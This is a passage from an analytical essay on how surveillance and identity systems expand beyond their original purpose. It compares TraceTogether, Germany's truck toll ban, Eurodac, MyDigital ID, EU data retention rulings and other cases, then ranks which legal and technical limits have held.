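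Singapore's figures are not enough to tell whether Giam was right. Ministers said about 350 people asked the government to delete their data in the month after the disclosure, while participation kept rising. But in May 2021 the government began requiring people to use the app or token to enter shopping centres, workplaces and many other places, so those who distrusted the system had little choice about joining. Some may have switched off Bluetooth once they were inside, which the sign-up figures would not show.

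Australia had made it a crime in May 2020 for police to use data from its own app, COVIDSafe, punishable by up to five years in prison. The app was voluntary, and over two years it identified only two infected people whom human tracers had missed. It also had technical problems, so its failure is weak evidence about trust, but a strict ban evidently doesn't guarantee that people will cooperate.

In February 2021, the Singapore government said it would eventually stop using both systems (MLex, *Singapore files urgent bill to limit police use of Covid-19 contact-tracing data*, 2021). Most venues stopped requiring check-ins in April 2022, and the government shut the systems down in February 2023. It announced that it had deleted all identifiable data from its servers except the TraceTogether data connected with the murder case, and it invited people to uninstall the app and return their tokens.

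### What the German gantries record

Germany has charged trucks by distance since January 2005. A device in each truck uses satellite positions to work out which toll roads the truck has taken. Gantries above the road measure and photograph passing trucks and record their number plates to check that they have paid. Toll Collect's *Data protection & security*, from the company that runs the system, says that drivers are not recognisable in the pictures. If the measurements show that a vehicle is exempt, the system deletes its picture within fractions of a second without reading the plate, so ordinary cars should leave no record.

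Germany's truck toll operator records each truck's plate and route, with places and times. These records are enough to reconstruct the truck's movements, according to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), an analysis by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

The original toll law already limited the data to toll collection and enforcement. In August 2003, more than a year before tolling began, someone stole a truck fitted with a toll device, and a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of its toll data. The court read the limit narrowly, in light of the police's general powers to obtain communications data. Büllesbach (2003) reported that Toll Collect asked the authorities to clarify whether it had to hand over such data.

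Parliament responded in 2004 by adding a sentence, suggested by the federal data protection commissioner, that forbids anyone to transmit, use or seize the data under any other law. This matters because naming one permitted purpose still leaves room for argument when another law lets police seize evidence. The research service concluded that, with the new wording, neither the code of criminal procedure nor the exceptions in general data protection law could give investigators access. In 2006 a regional court in Magdeburg also refused them toll data.

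### Killings that tested the ban

In 2005 a truck driver killed someone with his vehicle, and prosecutors could not use toll data to investigate him. The interior minister announced a bill to lift the restriction, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. The research service said that a total ban on using toll data in investigations could be open to challenge if the data were the only possible way to solve a murder, because the constitution obliges the state to prosecute crime and protect its citizens. But nothing showed that this was true of the 2005 case, and judges can't reinterpret a law against its clear wording. The researchers suggested that Parliament consider exceptions like those in general data protection law, but Parliament has not adopted them.

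The demand for police access to toll data returned after other crimes. Humanistische Union's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* records one such debate, after the murder of an 18-year-old pupil in Kassel. Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways and seriously injured a woman. The federal police, who had no access to toll data, set up their own plate readers along the routes he seemed to use and eventually caught him. The ban probably delayed his capture and didn't stop the police from recording other drivers' plates, but they did so only on selected stretches of road and for one investigation.

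The best argument for access is a case in which German police obtained toll data from Austria. DNA linked the murder of a French student in January 2014 in Kufstein, just across the Austrian border, to the murder of a 27-year-old jogger near Freiburg in November 2016. German police received more than 50,000 Austrian toll records, and billing data from Kufstein led them to a truck driver, whom they arrested in 2017, according to the news site stol.it. A German court convicted him of the Freiburg murder. If the first killing had happened a few kilometres away in Germany, the law would have kept the equivalent records from the police. Defenders of the ban have to accept that it might one day leave a murderer free.

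Giam's argument about cooperation is a weak reply here, since trucks have to pay the toll whether or not their drivers trust the system. Humanistische Union makes the better argument that the German parliament approved the system only on condition that nobody could use the data for anything else. If the government drops such a condition once the system is running, legislators have less reason to believe the next one will hold.

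An exception might also help less than the Austrian case suggests. Toll Collect now deletes journey data within 120 days, according to its *Data protection*, although it can keep records of unpaid tolls until it has dealt with them. The second murder came almost three years after the first, so under that limit German toll records from the time of the first would have been gone unless investigators had secured them early. An exception for murder would be reliably useful only if Parliament let Toll Collect keep records of every truck's movements for years, which would add far more surveillance capacity than the exception itself.

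### The ban in 2026

The ban appears intact after more than two decades of amendments. The government bill *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021) applied it to journey data that private toll providers send to the federal authority. *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), the act of 1 December 2025, lets inspectors collect more data from a truck's onboard device, including up to ten hours of its operating history, but doesn't change the provisions that contain the ban. Toll Collect tells customers that investigators cannot get its data, whatever they are investigating.

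Parliament has allowed the toll system to serve new purposes and collect new kinds of data while still denying the police access. The operator can now analyse journeys under pseudonyms to improve traffic flow and road safety, and the 2025 act allowed a phone app that records the toll sections a driver travels, according to Toll Collect.

| | TraceTogether | German truck toll |
|---|---|---|
| Was the limit in a statute before collection began? | No, the law came 11 months later | Yes, and Parliament strengthened it before tolling began |
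| Does it override general police powers? | Only since February 2021, and not for seven categories of serious crime | Yes, for all crimes |
| How long did or does the data last? | 25 days on the phone; the government deleted the uploaded data when the programme ended, except in the murder case | 120 days at most for journey data; longer for unpaid tolls |
| Is there a penalty for breach? | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both | None specific to the ban in the research service's account; general data protection law applies |

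The two countries' starting points probably explain much of the difference. In Singapore police had access by default, so opponents needed a new law to restrict it, and by then the police had already used their power. In Germany supporters of access need a new law, and they have failed to get one even when a recent murder was in the news. A parliamentary majority could still repeal the German ban, much as the US Congress suspended census secrecy in 1942.

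A ban also works only if officials know about it and respect it. During the pandemic, German law reserved contact-tracing data for health authorities. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. At their request, the local health office simulated an infection in Luca, a privately run check-in app, and obtained the details of 21 guests, whom the police then contacted. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis and apologised.

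## When defenses became surveillance, and which limits held

Germany's parliament banned the use of truck toll data for anything other than tolling before toll collection began. Most of the systems below started without such a clear limit. The years shown are the time between a system's launch and the first decision to extend it.

| Case | First purpose | Kinds of expansion | Years to first expansion | Who authorised it | Limit tested and result |
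|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | Tracking earnings for pensions | Purposes, users, compulsion | 7 | President, then Congress | Statutes: the Privacy Act had wide exceptions, but tax secrecy let a court block sharing |
| British wartime register | Conscription, security, rationing | Purposes, users | Unclear, at most 11 | Officials | Abolition: the cards ended, but the health service kept the numbers |
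| US wiretap mandate (CALEA) | Tapping phone networks | Services covered | 11 | Regulator | Statutory exclusion: broadband lost it, email kept it |
| Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database | Deciding which country handles a claim | Users, purposes, data | 10 | EU lawmakers | Purpose limitation: lawmakers rewrote the purpose |
| BT's Cleanfeed filter | Blocking child abuse pages | Purposes | 7 | High Court | No ban on reuse: the court extended it to piracy |
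| South Korea's real-name rule | Identifying commenters on election sites | More websites | 3 | Parliament | Court ruling: the general rule ended and has not returned |
| EU data retention | Investigating serious crime | Purposes | Varied by country | National governments, then the EU court | Court ruling: the directive fell, but national laws continued |
| Aadhaar | Welfare payments | Purposes, users, compulsion | 7 | Parliament and ministries | Court ruling: compulsory phone and bank linking ended, but private use returned |
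| German truck toll | Charging trucks | Purposes and data, but not police use | Unclear | Parliament | Statutory ban: it has kept police out |
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing | Users | 0 | Existing police law | Ministers' assurance: it failed, and a statute then narrowed police access |
| Malaysia's MyDigital ID | Online transactions | Purposes, compulsion | Under 1 | Government | Promise of voluntary use: it is weakening |
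| EU message-scanning exemption | Finding child abuse material | None | None | None | Expiry date: scanning lost its legal basis for under four months |
| British register of 2006 | Security, crime, immigration, services | None | None | None | Abolition: the government destroyed the data |
| Jamaica's 2017 ID law | National identification | None | None | None | Court ruling: a voluntary scheme replaced it |
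| Kenya's Huduma Namba | National identification | None | None | None | Two court rulings: a later government introduced a similar number |

Five of the eight expansions with a clear date came roughly seven years or more after launch. World opened to the public in 2023 and OpenAI began checking API customers' IDs in 2025, so even if neither system has expanded beyond its original purpose so far, that would be weak evidence that it won't later.

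### Features that went with expansion

A unique identifier shared across sectors makes it easier to expand an identity system to new uses, as happened with the Social Security number. But police searches of British passport photographs have grown without a shared number, because a face can also be used to link records.

Police want access to searchable biometric databases because they can use them to identify an unknown fingerprint or face. Eurodac opened in January 2003 to show whether an asylum seeker had already applied in another country. In 2013 EU lawmakers agreed to let national police and Europol, the EU's police agency, search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, starting in 2015. This makes asylum seekers, who can't refuse to give their fingerprints, easier to identify from a crime scene than most citizens. In 2024 lawmakers added face images and lowered the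 minimum age from 14 to six. But the far larger fingerprint collection in India's Aadhaar system has so far stayed closed to the police, even as other uses of the system multiplied.

Governments can also be tempted to find new uses for retained logs. European governments that made phone companies keep records for investigating serious crime later wanted to use them for lesser offences. But police access isn't inevitable, since investigators can't use the detailed journey records that the German toll operator keeps.

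Compulsory use helped Britain's wartime register spread, since officials could assume that everyone had a card. Malaysia's digital ID was voluntary at first, and compulsion came as part of its expansion.

Limits that the executive can change alone tend to fail fastest. TraceTogether and MyDigital ID expanded sooner than any other system in the table, and little more than official assurances restricted either one. Eurodac expanded even though doing so required legislation, but it took ten years.

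### How Malaysia's voluntary ID became hard to avoid

Malaysia introduced MyDigital ID in March 2024, mainly for online transactions and identity checks, according to Nationality For All's *Malaysia* (2026). Seven months later, the road transport department told users of its app that they would need the ID to log in, as Lye (2024) reported in *MyJPJ app users must have a MyDigital ID to use the app*. After several postponements, the rule took effect on 1 May 2026.

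In March 2025 the government also began automatically registering children and anyone who lost their identity card for MyDigital ID, according to Biometric Update's *Malaysia considers making MyDigital ID mandatory*. Registrations rose from roughly 12 million in May 2026 to 14.2 million by October, according to The Star's *MyDigital ID hits 14.2 million registrations with over 82 million logins* (2026). *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* (Liang, September 2026) described the ID as becoming essential to more services.

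AI fraud may become the reason for the next expansion of MyDigital ID. A senator asked the finance ministry how it was tackling AI-driven scams, and proposed making the ID mandatory for identity checks in the financial sector. The ministry replied that it was testing the ID as an additional check on bank customers and wanted to integrate it safely before considering broader requirements, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MyDigital ID financial integration under way, says ministry* (2026).

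Malaysia's digital minister says that MyDigital ID only authenticates people and doesn't store their personal or biometric data. That would limit what a thief could steal, but it hasn't stopped the ID from becoming compulsory for some services. In *One ID to rule them all*, Kathirgugan (2026) points out that the country's data protection law exempts the federal and state governments, and contrasts this with Singapore, which bound its public agencies by statute before digital ID became widespread. The comparison slightly overstates Singapore's safeguards, because that statute was already in force when police sought TraceTogether data.

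*MyDigital ID shows strong foundations* (2026), from the Malaysian research institute KRI, praises the system's technical base but finds that public information doesn't fully explain how oversight and redress work. Kathirgugan wants the government to publish who can query the system and how long it keeps logs. That would be a useful start, but officials could still change the rules on access and log retention without asking Parliament.

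### Did these cases become known because they went wrong?

Identity systems often become well known because they went wrong, so a list of well-known ones will exaggerate how often systems go wrong. Van Ark (2026), in *From 'Terrorizing the Other' to Securitising All*, traces how measures that states aimed at terrorism suspects, some of them temporary at first, became entrenched and spread to other people. One example is a European police network that first exchanged DNA, fingerprint and vehicle data and now also covers faces. Her examples are persuasive, but nobody has counted the registers that have served a single purpose for decades without attracting attention. Without that count, neither her article nor the table can show what share of identity systems expand.

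Secrecy also biases the record in the other direction. The public learned only in 2007 that the US Census Bureau had handed over names in 1943, and other secret uses may never have come out.

Comparing rules within the same system avoids some of this problem. Aadhaar numbers spread to banks and phone companies, while the fingerprints, which the law protected more strictly, stayed with the identity authority. The same government ran both, so its general attitude to privacy can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may exist because a number is easier to reuse than a fingerprint.

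Which limits work also depends on whether an expansion is made openly. EU lawmakers voted publicly to let police search Eurodac, and Congress voted on many new uses of the Social Security number. But DOGE staff shared data through an unapproved server without any such vote, as did a German health office that simulated an infection so that police could find witnesses. Audits, penalties and notices to the people affected can discourage this kind of quiet reuse. They don't restrain a legislature, so they would not have prevented most of the largest expansions in the table, which were made openly.

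### What governments did after losing in court

From 2006, an EU directive made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for investigating serious crime. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 because such "mass, indiscriminate" retention was disproportionate, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) explains. Several governments kept or rewrote their national laws. Britain passed a replacement in about three months. It was set to expire at the end of 2016, but by then Parliament had passed the broader Investigatory Powers Act.

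The Court then relaxed its limits. In 2016 it accepted targeted retention, and in 2020 it accepted general retention during a serious threat to national security. In April 2024 it let France use retained internet addresses to identify people who shared copyrighted files. An article on the law blog Verfassungsblog (2024) calls this a "steady retreat" and faults EU lawmakers for never setting clear limits. In *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group behind the case, accuses governments of deliberately ignoring the earlier rulings. Both could be right, since a court can hardly maintain limits for ten years if governments ignore them and lawmakers don't write them into law.

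The 2024 judgment did require companies to store different kinds of data so separately that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's private life. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed applying this approach to all retention of traffic and location data. The case concerns a 2022 Belgian law partly meant to combat fraud. Belgium's Constitutional Court had annulled two earlier retention laws.

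Szpunar concluded that several of the Belgian rules breach EU law, partly because companies may keep a very broad set of data without genuinely separating the categories (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges. If they follow it, governments could order companies to keep everyone's records to fight fraud, provided the companies keep the categories apart. The public's protection would then depend on how companies arrange their databases, which is much harder to check than whether they keep the data at all.

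A more sweeping ruling came in Jamaica, where a 2017 law required everyone to enrol in a national identity system, with criminal penalties for refusing. In April 2019, before enrolment began, three judges struck down the whole law, drawing on Justice Chandrachud's dissent in India's Aadhaar case. Parliament passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

Kenya had registered more than 35 million people for the Huduma Namba, a national identity number, when its High Court ruled on the scheme in January 2020. The judges barred the collection of DNA and location coordinates, and allowed the rest of the scheme only under a comprehensive legal framework. The government issued regulations that October and began distributing cards the next month. In October 2021 another judge ruled the card rollout unlawful because officials had not first assessed its risks to people's data. A new government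 dropped the Huduma Namba but in 2023 introduced another unique personal number, the Maisha Namba. Courts interrupted that rollout too, then let it resume.

Governments in India, Jamaica, Kenya and several EU countries brought back similar measures within about three years of losing in court, often with concessions such as voluntary enrolment. South Korea's general real-name rule is the exception, perhaps because the judges there found that it hardly worked, so politicians had less reason to revive it.

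### Ranking the limits by their record

The limit that has held best is a company's technical inability to comply. When Britain ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, Apple couldn't hand over keys it didn't have. The order did lead Apple to stop offering that encryption to new British users, but a government can rarely cause such a change without people noticing, and it can't recover data that a company never recorded.

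Deletion and abolition rank second. Their effect is permanent for the data they reach, as with Britain's 2006 register. They rank lower because someone could have used the data before it was deleted, and because governments rarely scrap a system that people depend on. Parts of a system can also survive, as Britain's wartime identity numbers did.

Statutory bans come third, but how well they hold depends heavily on their wording. Precise bans, such as those in the German toll law and the US tax code, have held up much better than the vaguer ones in the US Privacy Act. A legislature can also lift its own ban, as Congress did with census secrecy during the Second World War.

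Court rulings can stop a scheme that neither ministers nor legislators would give up, so they are valuable when the other limits have failed. They should not rank lower only because governments try again afterward. In practice, though, they have changed the terms of identity systems more often than they have ended them.

Oversight bodies have done better against companies than against governments. Regulators in several countries stopped World from operating or ordered it to delete data. South Korea's privacy and human rights commissions did win alternatives to the face check for phones, but Britain's biometrics commissioner can do little more than comment on police plans. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the US Privacy Act needs independent oversight as well as wider coverage.

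Expiry dates appear to be the weakest limit, though the evidence comes from only a few cases. Britain replaced its temporary retention law with a broader one, and the EU restored its scanning exemption within four months of its lapse. Expiry dates do give opponents some leverage, which members of the European Parliament used to exclude encrypted messages from the exemption.

### Justifying a system before buying it

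According to Kimery (2026), in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*, the American research organisation RAND has proposed a limit that would apply earlier, requiring security agencies to justify their need for biometric, digital identity and AI systems before acquiring them. This makes sense because governments rarely remove a capability once people depend on it.

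But pension, welfare, health and transport officials built most of the systems in the table, and the police asked for access later. To prevent that kind of expansion, the same test would have to apply whenever a security agency wants to use someone else's database.

A system built to meet a genuine need can still be used to harm the people registered in it. Before the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, international organisations helped introduce biometric registers there, including payroll systems for police, soldiers and judges. These registers can reduce fraud by exposing invented employees. U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, relays a Human Rights Watch account of a former judge who tried to renew his passport so he could leave the country. Officials scanned his fingerprints, found him in a payroll database, learned what his job had been and arrested him.

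No Afghan privacy law could have bound the Taliban, so an agency buying an identity system should also have to explain what a hostile successor could do with it and how quickly staff could destroy the data.

### Four current defenses

A bank that compares a customer's face with a state database can catch a thief who has put his own photograph on someone else's document, or an invented identity that the state has never registered. The check may still accept an injected deepfake of a real customer, and it does not protect a victim who willingly sends money to a scammer.

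Searching that database for an unknown face would then be a fairly small step. The state needs the photographs for its identity documents, so it can't delete them. The most important limit would be a statutory ban on other uses that expressly overrides police powers, as Germany's toll law does. The state could also delete the log after a few weeks, which would leave time to notice one person's identity appearing at many banks.

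Face checks for SIM cards can stop people from opening phone lines with stolen or forged identity documents, but not from selling lines they opened in their own names. If the software compares the customer's face with the photo on their identity card and keeps nothing, it adds little surveillance capacity, because the phone company already knows the customer's name. If companies kept the images, they would hold the faces of most adults alongside records of where their phones had been.

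Not storing faces therefore matters most for SIM checks. Customers can't verify for themselves that their faces aren't stored, so a regulator needs to inspect the systems, including contractors' systems.

Requiring a legal name for every account with an AI company would help the company enforce bans and trace threats, but it would do little against scammers and would create an archive of named people's private conversations. The company could store names and conversations separately, much as Szpunar suggests for phone records, but it could later decide to link them. The most important limit would therefore be to make the company technically unable to link the two, by not collecting ordinary users' names.

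Unlinkable personhood credentials make it hard to run thousands of fake accounts, but they do little against voice cloning or a scam run from one account. They add little ability to track people, though enrolment records still exist and the issuer can still refuse someone a credential.

Since the technology already limits tracking, the main remaining danger is that people will be unable to manage without the credential. Malaysia's experience suggests that this can happen gradually, one login page at a time. The most important limit would be a law that requires services to offer another means of access and lets people appeal when an issuer refuses them a credential. Such a law would be easier to pass before websites depend on the credential.
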